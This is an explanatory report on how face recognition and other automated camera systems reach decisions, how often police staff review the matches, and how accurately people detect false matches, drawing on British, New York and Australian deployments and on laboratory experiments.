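# Human review of face recognition and automated cameras, and who is accountable when no person sees the image

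## How does an automated camera reach a decision, and where can a person step in?

Face recognition software compares pictures of faces and measures how similar they are. Police use it to identify people in crime footage and to find wanted people in a crowd. Airports use it to check travellers against their passports, and phones use it as a lock. Other automated camera systems include roadside cameras that read number plates or photograph drivers holding a phone, and security cameras that detect guns. These systems analyse pictures and flag people, and a flag can lead to an arrest, a fine or a search.

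Every police force in England and Wales now uses face recognition to search custody photographs, and at least 13 have used it on live crowds, according to *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a guide from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The Home Office promises that a trained officer always checks the result, so police never rely on the machine alone. The value of that promise depends on what the officer sees, how early they see it, and whether their job is to judge the picture or to decide what happens next.

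### From a face to a score

When a man walks past a police camera van, the camera films him and the software searches the video for faces as fast as the hardware allows. It can only use a face inside what the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) calls the "zone of recognition", the part of the camera's field of view where faces are sharp and large enough. Further settings then reject poor images. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the software of two British police forces for the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. In London he required at least 60 pixels between the eyes, along with minimum scores for how clearly the software had found a face and how squarely it pointed at the camera. Strict settings exclude some faces, so a wanted man who is looking down may never be compared. Looser settings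 found more of the people Mansfield was looking for, but some of the extra faces were poor images and more liable to match the wrong person.

If the face passes, the software converts it into a template, a long list of numbers. A neural network does the converting. Its makers have trained it so that two photographs of one person give similar lists and photographs of two people give dissimilar ones. The software then compares templates and never goes back to the pictures. A common way to do it is to treat the two lists, *a* and *b*, as arrows and take the cosine of the angle between them:

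similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Arrows that point the same way score 1. Each commercial maker has its own templates and scale, so a police force that changes its software has to make new templates from the original photographs. It also can't interpret the new scores by the old scale. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests most of the world's face recognition software, warns that scores from different algorithms are not comparable. A score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the two photographs show the same person.

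The software reports a match when the score is above a set value, called the threshold. Two photographs of the same person mostly score higher than photographs of two different people, but the two groups overlap. In Mansfield's searches of still photographs, the highest score between two different people, leaving out identical twins, was 0.653. In 13 of about 4,000 searches, the right person scored below that, typically because of reflections in glasses or shadows over the eyes, so no threshold could have sorted all of those pairs correctly.

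Someone has to choose which errors to accept. Mansfield sent volunteers through the crowd at five police deployments in the summer of 2022, then compared the recorded footage with 178,000 custody photographs. He also estimated how many false alerts a watchlist of 10,000 would produce, which is close to the size the Metropolitan Police had been using.

| Threshold | People on the list found | False alerts per pass, list of 178,000 | Estimate for a list of 10,000 |
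|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | under 0.004% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |

Looser face detection raised the share of people found at the 0.60 threshold to 89%, but with a false alert rate of 0.017%, or about 1 in 6,000. The Home Office quotes these two figures. The choice of threshold also affects who gets flagged by mistake. At 0.56, 22 of the 33 volunteers with a false alert were Black, though Black volunteers made only 29% of the passes. At 0.60 and above, there were too few false alerts to show any significant difference between groups. A person first shapes the outcome by choosing the threshold, before any face has appeared.

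### One comparison or ten thousand

A phone lock makes a one-to-one comparison. Someone claims to be the owner, and the software checks that person's face against one stored template. The error rate that matters for security is the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly reports as matches. The police van makes a one-to-many comparison. The passer-by has not claimed an identity, so the software checks their face (the probe image) against every photograph on the watchlist (the gallery).

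Each of those comparisons is another chance of a mistake. If the false match rate is *f* and the gallery holds *N* photographs, the chance that an innocent passer-by matches at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or roughly *N* × *f* when that product is small.

A false match rate of one in a million is excellent for a phone, but against a watchlist of 10,000 it produces a false alert for about 1 passer-by in 100. Reducing that to 1 in 6,000 with the same watchlist requires a false match rate of around one in 60 million. Searching therefore needs a higher threshold than checking a claimed identity to give the same security, as Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*.

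Some strangers are more likely than others to cause a false match, but the formula treats them all as equally risky. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2022), the expected number of false matches for a group also depends on how many of its members are in the gallery and how readily the software confuses them with one another. Individuals differ too. One of Mansfield's volunteers scored above 0.6 against five different strangers, and he could not find out why.

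### Lists and alerts

Police use the van for live face recognition, but most of their face searches are retrospective. An officer has a still from a shop camera or a doorbell and wants a name. The search returns a candidate list, which ranks the stored faces that score highest. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes two settings for this search, the number of candidates and an optional threshold, and assumes lists of up to 200 candidates.

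Without a threshold, a search always returns a full list of faces, even if the police have never photographed the person. The face at the top is only the most similar one on file. Mansfield found the right person in first place every time, and the laboratory's 2025 test of a different product did so in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. These figures can mislead because they cover only searches in which the right person was in the gallery, and the photographs were generally good. How to tell when the person is absent is still a research problem. The usual remedy is a threshold on the top score. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) proposes also using the ranks of the top candidate's other photographs.

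A higher threshold for listing possible matches gives police fewer leads. British forces search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. Police chiefs raised its threshold in 2024 to reduce bias, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the change the next month. Some of the lost matches were presumably correct and others were lookalikes, but the two percentages don't show how many there were of each.

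Grother, who runs face recognition tests at NIST, calls the two set-ups "investigation", where the threshold is zero and a person works through the candidates, and "lights out" identification, where the threshold is high and the system's answer stands. A live police alert falls between the two. The software reports no match for nearly everyone, and when it does report one, an officer gets two pictures side by side and has perhaps seconds to compare them. Unlike the reviewer of a 200-face list, who knows that nearly all of the faces must be wrong, the officer starts with a match the software has already reported.

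Other automated cameras give the reviewer a different, possibly easier, task than comparing faces. A plate reader converts the picture into letters and digits and searches for them on a list, such as one of stolen cars. A person can usually check the reading against the photograph, but the photograph won't show whether the list is out of date. Phone-use and seatbelt cameras use a classifier, rather than a gallery search, to score the picture for a phone in a hand or a strap across a chest. The number plate is then used to identify the vehicle's owner, who may not have been driving. A gun detector scores regions of a video frame for the shape of a weapon. Like face recognition, it has a threshold and produces false alerts, but the reviewer has to identify an object rather than a person.

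### Who looks, and at what

In a retrospective search, a person picks from a list of candidates. The NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a long version of this process. A trained investigator compares each candidate with the probe image, feature by feature, from hairline to scars. Other investigators review the choice, and a supervisor approves it. If the investigator picks nobody, the search produces no suspect.

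In live face recognition, a person checks each alert. The College of Policing divides the work between an operator, who runs the system, and an engagement officer in the street, who decides whether to approach. If they reject the match from the pictures, police forces record a "false alert". If they discover the mistake only after talking to the person, forces record a "confirmed false alert". Nothing happens unless an officer acts on the alert, but there is little time to decide because the person is walking away.

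A cheaper arrangement is to let the system's output take effect and have a person review only a sample of cases, or only those that are appealed. For example, a traffic camera system may send penalty notices automatically, with an official looking at the photograph only if the driver objects. Sampling can expose a badly aimed camera, but it doesn't catch mistakes in individual notices outside the sample. Appeals shift the burden of review onto the person fined, who has to notice the mistake and decide it is worth contesting.

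Finally, the system may decide without any person involved. A phone's face lock works this way, and hardly anyone minds because an owner it rejects can type a passcode. The same arrangement is harder to accept when there is no such fallback and more is at stake.

Real systems mix these. Even where an officer checks every alert, the software passes over everyone who scores below the threshold and deletes their data without an officer checking. At a threshold of 0.60, it missed 11 to 15% of the times someone on Mansfield's list passed the camera. A promise of human review therefore covers false alerts but not the people the software misses.

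Human review may also cover less of the decision than it appears to. Whether two images show the same person and whether to act on the match are separate questions, so a correct match can still lead to the wrong action. Software and a reviewer can both correctly identify a customer in shop footage who had nothing to do with the theft. A plate reader can correctly read the plate of a stolen car that its owner got back last week. Under the NYPD's rules, a possible match is only a lead, and an arrest needs corroboration, meaning other evidence that ties the person to the crime. But Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law found that few US police policies, if any, spell out what counts as enough corroboration, according to Security Management's *New Research Identifies Weaknesses in Policies, Procedures for U.S. Law Enforcement*.

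Garvie also counted the steps of a typical American search, and people are at work in nearly all of them. Officers select the probe photograph, choose the database, and edit the picture, sometimes to the point of modelling parts of the face that the camera missed. Then the algorithm runs. Officers review the candidates and follow up. A reviewer near the end of that chain may be comparing a suspect with a face that a colleague partly made up. (The NYPD allows only cropping, rotation and brightness correction.)

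### Why a tiny error rate still needs a reviewer

Suppose 20 people in a crowd of 100,000 are wanted. The system finds 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 1 in 6,000 of everyone else.

True alerts: 20 × 0.9 = 18

False alerts: 99,980 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 17

The system correctly flagged 18 of the 20 wanted people in the crowd and wrongly flagged 17 of about 100,000 innocent passers-by, or 0.017%. An officer who receives an alert therefore has little better than even odds of looking at the right person, because innocent people outnumber wanted ones by about 5,000 to one. At the same error rates, about nine alerts in ten would be false if the crowd contained 2 wanted people, and about one in twelve if it contained 200. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* advises a false alert rate of 0.1% or less in most scenarios, and a system at that limit would produce 100 false alerts beside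 the 18 true ones. A reviewer who rejected four false alerts in five and kept every true one would cut the wrong stops from 17 to three or four, but real reviewers both accept false alerts and reject true ones.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) accuses the Metropolitan Police of using the error rate per face scanned to obscure how often its alerts are wrong. At Oxford Circus in February 2020, the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one genuine one. The system therefore wrongly flagged 0.08% of the faces it scanned, but seven of its eight alerts were false. Both figures are correct. An officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the second, because the first measures how likely the system is to wrongly flag a passer-by.

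Recent deployments have had false alert rates much lower than 1 in 6,000. The Metropolitan Police reported a rate of 0.0003% over more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. A stricter threshold could explain much of the gap, though that is a guess. But how likely an alert is to be correct still depends on how many wanted people walk past. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, in south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras, and police made 173 arrests and had one false alert, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports over 330,000 faces scanned, one false alert and no correct ones. The error rate per face was about the same in both places, but the only alert at the stations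 was wrong, compared with well under 1% of alerts in Croydon, if each arrest there followed its own alert.

Comparing the pictures did not resolve the Croydon error either. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* reports that officers briefly stopped the person before confirming that the match was wrong.

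## How often does a person check what the system flags?

Under the NYPD's February 2026 policy, a face search should go through an investigator, the investigator's peers and a supervisor. The detective who asked for the search also has to run a background check on the candidate. The policy defines a "possible match candidate" as someone who has been through all of these steps, so a name that skipped the supervisor doesn't officially count as one. But the policy lists the background check before the peer review, which suggests that the detective may already have the name when the supervisor first sees it.

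On 17 November 2026 the city's Department of Investigation, which includes an inspector general for the police, reported gaps in the NYPD's training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. The department also found that the NYPD largely complies with the POST Act, a 2020 city law that requires the police to publish their policies on surveillance technology. Complying with that law doesn't show that officers follow the policies.

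### A third of which searches?

The NYPD ran about 26,000 face searches in 2025, and supervisors did not review about a third of one group of searches. Press accounts disagree about which group. *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, repeats a report by the local news site Patch that the Intelligence Division ran all 26,000 searches and that supervisors did not review a third of them. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), published five days later, repeats a report by the trade publication Biometric Update that the Facial Identification Section ran the 26,000 searches and that supervisors did not review a third of the Intelligence Division's searches.

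Biometric Update's version better fits how the NYPD seems to divide the work. The Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter asking the inspector general to investigate, describes an Intelligence Division unit that searches after the Facial Identification Section has found no match. If the two groups are separate, the number of unreviewed searches is unknown. CaraComp puts it at about 8,700, but that is a third of 26,000, which would be the other unit's total.

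The unreviewed searches may also have been the ones that most needed review. When the first unit finds nobody, it is probably because the police have never photographed the person or because the picture is poor. A second search can still return lookalikes, but the right person is less likely to be among them. This is an inference from the order of the searches, and the error rate could be low. The Intelligence Division is the only part of the NYPD allowed to investigate political activity, so a wrong name there could draw someone into an especially sensitive inquiry.

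Some searches went beyond the NYPD's own arrest and parole photographs. CaraComp reports that one unit made nearly 100 approved requests for US Customs and Border Protection to search outside photo collections. NYPD policy allows outside searches only if three senior officials approve the specific case. After they approve a search, someone still has to compare the faces it returns.

In other cases, a supervisor's review could have achieved little even if it had happened. CaraComp, citing Patch, reports that investigators broke department policy by using public photographs of well-known people as stand-ins for the person they were looking for. A supervisor could confirm that a candidate looks like the celebrity, but that is weak evidence that the candidate is the person in the crime footage.

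The share of missing reviews is uncertain because an auditor can usually count only what a unit has written down. The records have gaps, so some reviews counted as missing may have taken place. A supervisor's signature also doesn't show whether they studied the match for ten minutes or approved it after two seconds.

### British searches of stored photographs

The Home Office promises that a trained officer always checks a match. In November 2026 His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, reported problems on both sides of that check. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the findings as the Guardian reported them.

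Some users had uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces before the check. A reviewer can compare such an image with a custody photograph as carefully as the rules require and still have too little detail to judge whether they match. The reviewer could decline to make a comparison, but only if the force accepts "can't tell" as an answer.

Inspectors found that, after the check, some investigators didn't know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and that they had to make further enquiries before taking enforcement action. Others knew this but didn't always make enough enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the match and took inappropriate action. So even when a trained officer does the promised comparison and passes on only a "possible match", a colleague may treat it as an identification. The findings show that this happens, but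 not how often.

### Live alerts

Police in Western Australia ran live face recognition at 43 locations from 22 June to 31 October 2026. The cameras scanned about 1.38 million faces, a person reviewed each alert, and police made 122 arrests, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026), which takes the totals from Biometric Update. Nine alerts were wrong. Police Commissioner Col Blanch said officers spoke to all nine people and arrested none.

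This is better coverage than New York's, but it isn't clear that reviewing the pictures caught any mistakes. In all nine cases an officer still approached the wrong person, and the mistake was discovered only then or later. The same happened with the one false alert in Croydon.

On a more favourable reading, police counted only the mistakes that reached officers on the street. The College of Policing's guidance for British forces separates these "confirmed false alerts" from alerts that officers reject on screen, but the Western Australian total is a single number. That total of nine could mean that the software made nine mistakes and reviewers missed them all, or that it made, for example, 29 and reviewers caught 20 of them from the pictures.

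The reported error rate, 0.00065% of faces scanned, has the same ambiguity. That is about one wrong alert per 153,000 faces, roughly twice the Metropolitan Police's rate of 0.0003%. The Metropolitan Police's rate implies around ten false alerts in three million faces, and the BBC reports that, according to the force, none of its false alerts led to an arrest. Forces' rates aren't comparable if one force counts the alerts its officers reject on screen and another doesn't.

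The force plans to increase the number of deployments each week. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) presents a Green London Assembly member's own tracking of these deployments since 2020, as an alternative to the force's published account.

Checking every live alert takes little work. Western Australia's 132-day trial produced 122 arrests and nine wrong alerts, together about one a day. Some correct alerts may have led to no arrest, but one officer could check them all even if the total were several times higher. New York runs 26,000 searches a year, an average of 71 a day, and each can return a list of faces. Not every search produces a candidate for a supervisor to approve, but the workload is still far heavier, which gives busy staff a reason to skip a step.

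That may help to explain why the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found better compliance in live face recognition than in retrospective searches, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*. Publicity could be another reason, since campaigners can watch a camera van in the street but not an officer searching custody photographs in an office.

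### Who checks the reviewers?

The regulator wants police forces to give staff who use face recognition clear senior oversight. It audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. The forces may not carry out everything they accepted, and partial acceptance can leave out the more demanding measures.

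New York's police have been less receptive. The inspector general earlier sent the NYPD 15 recommendations related to the POST Act, and the department rejected 14, including two on how it used and audited face recognition, the Daily Dot reported. At a council hearing in February 2025, Council Member Tiffany Cabán complained that the statistics on the NYPD's face recognition web page stopped at 2019. Deputy Commissioner Gerber conceded that officers had not always followed department policies perfectly, according to *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches* (2025), citymeetings.nyc's summary of the exchange. The 2026 investigation produced another 17 recommendations, according to CaraComp, citing ID Tech Wire. The Chief quotes an NYPD spokesperson as saying the department is reviewing the report.

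To find out whether supervisors review matches or just sign off on them, an auditor would need to know how often they overrule an investigator's choice. A low rate could mean that investigators choose well or that supervisors approve everything, so the auditor would also need to re-check a sample of approved matches. Under the NYPD's procedure, a detective receives a report of negative results whether a supervisor refused the candidate or the search found none. Counting those reports wouldn't show how often supervisors refuse candidates unless the unit also logged the reason for each report.

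## How well do people spot a false match?

Even a supervisor who studies every match will approve some wrong ones, because comparing strangers' faces is harder than it feels. Most people can recognise a friend in a bad photograph because they have seen that face in many lights and moods. A reviewer who has never met the suspect has only two pictures, and has to work out which differences come from the camera, a haircut or ten years of ageing, and which mean the pictures show two different people.

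In 1999 Bruce and colleagues showed volunteers a young man's photograph and asked them to find him among ten other photographs, if he was there. The pictures were sharp, front-on and taken minutes apart, yet people got 30% of the answers wrong, according to *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015). Judging one pair at a time can be easier. Untrained people score about 90% on the Glasgow Face Matching Test, but its matching photographs come from a single session. The Kent Face Matching Test pairs a passport-style picture with a student ID photograph, taken nearly nine months apart on average. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) reports 66% accuracy on that test, where guessing would score 50%.

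### The software picks the lookalikes

A face recognition search returns the highest-scoring strangers, who tend to look alike to people too. This makes them harder to reject than random strangers, most of whom a reviewer could rule out at a glance by age or sex. The University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* (2026) compared commercial and open-source algorithms with 4,000 people and found that the two generally agree about which faces are similar. The agreement isn't complete, which gives reviewers a chance to catch the software's mistakes. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) found that human experts and neural networks disagreed about how similar faces were.

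A bigger gallery contains closer lookalikes. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects witnesses. 104 student volunteers learnt a man's face by sorting photographs of him from photographs of other men. After a short break, they looked for him in a lineup of six pictures, shown one at a time. In most of the lineups, he was replaced by the most similar stranger that software found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police photographs. The other five faces stayed the same.

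Volunteers wrongly picked the lookalike 8% of the time when it came from the smallest gallery, 9% when it came from the middle one, and 20% when it came from the largest. The lookalike from the smallest gallery was chosen only slightly more often than the other faces in the lineup, which each drew about 6% of the choices on average, while the one from the largest gallery was chosen more than twice as often as the average for the other faces. People who picked someone from the largest-gallery lineups were also somewhat more confident than those who did so in the 5,000-photograph condition, but no more likely to be correct.

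These percentages don't apply to police reviewers, who see both pictures on the screen and don't rely on memory. The experiment also used only eight suspects, so a couple of unusually close lookalikes could have caused much of the increase. But the mechanism should apply to reviewers too, and police galleries can be hundreds of times larger than 24,000.

Better software has the same side effect. Argueta and colleagues describe an experiment in which Clothier and colleagues gave examiners candidate lists from older and newer algorithms. With the newer lists, examiners were worse both at finding the person they were looking for when he was on the list and at noticing when he wasn't. The newer software had filled the rest of the list with strangers who looked more like him. Longer lists also made examiners less accurate. When Heyer and colleagues gave Australian government face examiners lists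 of 10, 50 and 100 candidates, the longer ones led to more false alarms and fewer correct finds.

### Passport officers against students

White and colleagues ran the first published test of how people handle candidate lists from a real system. For each applicant, they searched a database of more than a million passport photographs with the face recognition software that Australian passport staff used. The software returned the eight most similar strangers. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked stranger with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide that the applicant wasn't there.

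The 48 students and members of the public got 47.6% of the lists right. The 24 passport officers who reviewed such lists as part of their job, typically about 60 a day, got 48.1%. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50% but caught no fraud. Seven facial examiners, specialists who make detailed comparisons in suspected fraud cases, scored 69.1%.

The officers had been in the job for between two months and 26 years, and the longer-serving ones were not measurably more accurate. Individual scores among the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%, so accuracy depended heavily on who reviewed a list. Passport officers had done no better without software. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers compared photo cards with the people presenting them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else.

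The lists were hard partly because people age. The two photographs of an adult applicant were almost ten years apart on average, and a third of the applicants were children. But participants also did badly on lists that didn't include the applicant, which ageing can't explain. White and colleagues blame the size of the database, which let the software find closer lookalikes than researchers had picked by hand for earlier tests.

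Half the lists contained the right person, whereas one estimate put fraudulent passport applications at 1 in 400. People are worse at noticing things that rarely turn up, so real passport officers may miss a larger share of the fraud than these figures suggest. The software is also more than a decade old. If Clothier and colleagues are right, a modern version would put the right person on the list more often, and the other faces on the list would be harder to reject.

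### 801 reviewers, four algorithms

The experiment by Edakoth and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on false matches from current software. They ran four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy on good, passport-style photographs of 2,087 people. Leaving out twins, this gave about 2.2 million comparisons per algorithm, or nearly nine million in total. For each algorithm, they found four thresholds that would let through one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million comparisons between different people.

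The thresholds define three bands. A pair in the loosest band counts as a match when the false match rate is one in 1,000 but not when it is one in 10,000. A pair in the strictest band still counts as a match at one in 100,000. From each band, the researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs for each algorithm. They added the three lowest-scoring pairs that really showed the same person and still passed the highest threshold.

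That made 12 pairs per algorithm, and each of 801 untrained volunteers judged one set. They answered on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different".

Untrained reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest band, about 10% in the middle one and 21% in the strictest. They therefore caught about four in five false matches even at the strictest setting, but they also rejected 33% of the true pairs. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022), Barragan and colleagues had expected false matches at secure settings to be rare and much harder for people to detect, because the two strangers would share features that people notice.

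Edakoth and colleagues found that reviewers caught about 91% of false matches in the loosest band and 79% in the strictest. The share that reviewers wrongly accepted more than doubled, but the discussion section overstates the effect by claiming that detection rates "dropped by more than half".

### Skill and caution

A reviewer who rejected every pair would catch all the false matches without looking at a single face. To judge how good people are at the task, a researcher therefore needs to separate their ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart from their general readiness to answer "same". Psychologists call the first sensitivity, written *d′*, and the second response bias, or criterion, written *c*:

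*d′* = *z*(true pairs accepted) − *z*(false matches accepted)

*c* = −½ [*z*(true pairs accepted) + *z*(false matches accepted)]

*z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. In the loosest band, 67% gives 0.44 and 8.5% gives −1.37, so *d′* is 0.44 + 1.37 = 1.81. Someone who couldn't tell the pairs apart at all would have a *d′* of zero. A positive *c* means the reviewer leans towards "different".

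Sensitivity (*d′*) fell from 1.81 in the loosest band to 1.24 in the strictest. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, a reviewer shown one true pair and one false match would correctly say which was which about 90% of the time at a *d′* of 1.81, and about 81% of the time at 1.24.

The bias score, *c*, also fell, from 0.46 to 0.18, and Edakoth and colleagues interpret this as reviewers becoming less inclined to answer "different". That reading seems doubtful. The pairs came in random order and nobody told the reviewers which band a pair belonged to, so they had no reason to be more cautious in one band than in another. Because the formula uses the same 67% for true pairs each time, *c* falls when reviewers accept more false matches, even if only the similarity of the faces has changed.

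The positive overall score probably reflects some caution, which the design encouraged. Nine of every 12 pairs showed different people, and a volunteer who noticed this would sensibly start to favour answering "different people". The pairs that did show the same person were the least similar ones available, so reviewers would probably score higher than 67% on ordinary correct matches.

How well reviewers spotted false matches depended on which algorithm had produced them. In the strictest band, the published scores for sensitivity and bias imply that reviewers accepted about 29% of the false matches from one algorithm and 16 or 17% of those from two others, though all four algorithms were about equally accurate by the usual tests. A police force that chooses software on accuracy alone might therefore end up with errors its staff are bad at catching. Edakoth and colleagues want buyers to test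 for this.

The suggestion is sensible, but the evidence for the size of the gap is thin. Each algorithm supplied three false matches per band, and some appeared in two sets, so the strictest band contained only nine different pairs. With 801 reviewers, the averages for those nine pairs are precise, but they don't show much about how reviewers would do on other pairs. A single pair of people who look almost identical could account for much of the difference between algorithms.

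### Fewer errors, each harder to catch

A strict threshold may still be a good idea. Suppose software compares 1,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 10,000 other people, making 10 million comparisons. The thresholds determine how many false matches fall in each band, and multiplying that number by the share that reviewers accept gives the number left after review.

| Band (false match rate) | *d′* | False matches in 10 million comparisons | Share accepted | Left after review |
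|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1.81 | 9,000 | 8.5% | 765 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1.70 | 900 | about 10% | about 90 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 1.24 | 90 | 21% | 19 |

Another ten false matches would score above the highest threshold. No reviewer saw any like these, so between two and all ten might get past review. If the threshold were set at one in 1,000, all of these errors would reach the reviewer and roughly 880 would get through. Moving it to one in 100,000 would leave between 21 and 29. Reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors they see at the stricter threshold, but the software has removed so many of the easy ones that far fewer innocent people are wrongly matched. The stricter threshold also makes the software miss more of the people police are looking for.

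These totals are probably too high for the conditions of the experiment, especially in the loosest band. With about 2.2 million comparisons, each algorithm would have about 2,000 pairs in that band, and the reviewers saw only the top three, which should be harder to reject than a typical pair. The strictest band would hold only about 20 pairs per algorithm, so its top three are closer to typical.

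Live face recognition can need a false match rate of around one in 60 million, which is much stricter than any rate in the experiment. Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do worse at that rate, but their data don't show how much worse. The mistaken approaches in Croydon and Western Australia would fit with that expectation, though the published totals may leave out false matches that officers rejected on screen.

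In the imaginary crowd with 18 true alerts and 17 false ones, an untrained reviewer who performed as people did in the experiment's strictest band would reduce the wrong stops from 17 to about four, but would also reduce the correct ones from 18 to 12. A force that had promised to catch wanted people might be unhappy with that reviewer and press them to approve more alerts.

Police work differs from the experiment in other ways, most of which would make the reviewer's job harder. The volunteers had no time limit and judged only 12 pairs. Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) cites experiments in which time pressure reduced accuracy and people got considerably worse at spotting mismatches over a single long session. The volunteers also saw only front-on, evenly lit photographs, and they didn't know the algorithm's result, whereas an officer who receives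 an alert knows that the software has reported a match.

### When the picture is poor

Shop cameras seldom capture faces as clearly as passport photographs do. Merino and colleagues measured how well untrained reviewers match faces as image detail decreases. They showed 100 people a sharp police photograph beside a degraded one and gave them 15 seconds to decide whether both showed the same man. The researchers used an algorithm to choose hard pairs, as a search would, and reduced one picture in each pair to between 30 and 5 pixels between the eyes. Mansfield's London tests required at least 60, so live systems with such a setting would have rejected all the degraded faces, though a retrospective search may still accept them.

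| Pixels between the eyes | People correct | People's certainty | Algorithm correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66% | 79% | 97% |
| 20 | 64% | 79% | 98% |
| 15 | 58% | 78% | 100% |
| 10 | 51% | 77% | 95% |
| 5 | 36% | 71% | 27% |

At 10 pixels, people were guessing but hardly seemed to know it. Their certainty score, which gives full weight to a definite answer and half weight to a "probably", had dropped by only two points. They also decided faster on the worst images than on the better ones, perhaps because there was less to examine. Accuracy at the lowest resolution was 36%, lower than a coin toss would give, though some of the shortfall may come from people sensibly answering "unsure", which couldn't count as correct.

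The algorithm's results weaken the case for using a reviewer as a safeguard against blurry pictures. Between 10 and 30 pixels, it was right at least 95% of the time, while people scored at or not far above chance on the same pairs. A reviewer who overruled it on such images would usually make the result worse. At 5 pixels the algorithm's accuracy fell sharply and people did slightly better than it did, possibly because they used hair, ears and the outline of the head. The test covered one open-source algorithm judging one pair at a time, and searching millions of photographs is harder.

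People rely on hair even when they can see other features. Argueta and colleagues noticed that their volunteers sometimes rejected genuine photographs of a man they had just studied because he had cut his hair. A shop-camera picture of someone in a hat shows a reviewer less of every feature except those that are easiest to change.

Poor images also affect which faces the software sends to the reviewer. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2026), in *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images*, degraded computer-generated faces and searched for them in sets of 167. Heavy blur and low resolution made the software miss the right person much more often, while false matches generally became rarer as the pictures got worse. The effect on false matches depends on the threshold and the algorithm, and other researchers have found that blur or low resolution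 can produce more of them. A search without a threshold gives the reviewer a full list however poor the image is, so if blur has pushed the right person off the list, every face on it is wrong.

Even trained examiners make many mistakes when the images are poor. Merino and colleagues describe an experiment by Norell and colleagues in which 17 forensic experts compared studio photographs with surveillance images. The experts were right 94 to 99% of the time on the best images and 45 to 54% on the worst. They did become less certain as the quality fell, which is useful because their opinions may lead to an arrest.

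### Trained examiners

With usable pictures and enough time, trained examiners are clearly better than other people at comparing faces. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of 57 facial examiners on 20 very difficult pairs of faces. The examiners had three months and could use their own tools. Accuracy was the chance that a person would rate a random pair showing the same face as more alike than a random pair showing different faces, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median examiner scored 0.93 and the median student 0.68.

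Examiners rarely made the worst kind of mistake, giving the strongest "same person" rating to 0.9% of the pairs that showed different people. Students made confident errors much more often. But examiners' accuracy varied widely. Some made no errors, and at least one scored below the median student. A court or police force that knows only that an examiner checked the match can't tell how accurate that examiner is.

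The same experiment included 30 facial reviewers, who make quicker comparisons to produce leads, which is closer to ordinary police work. Their median was 0.87. This seems to contradict the Australian results, in which passport officers did no better than students. The results may differ because the job title covers people with different levels of training. The reviewers in the 2018 test had forensic training, while the passport officers had typically received a small amount of training when they started. *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* (2026) states the general finding that examiners, and some groups of reviewers, outperform the public.

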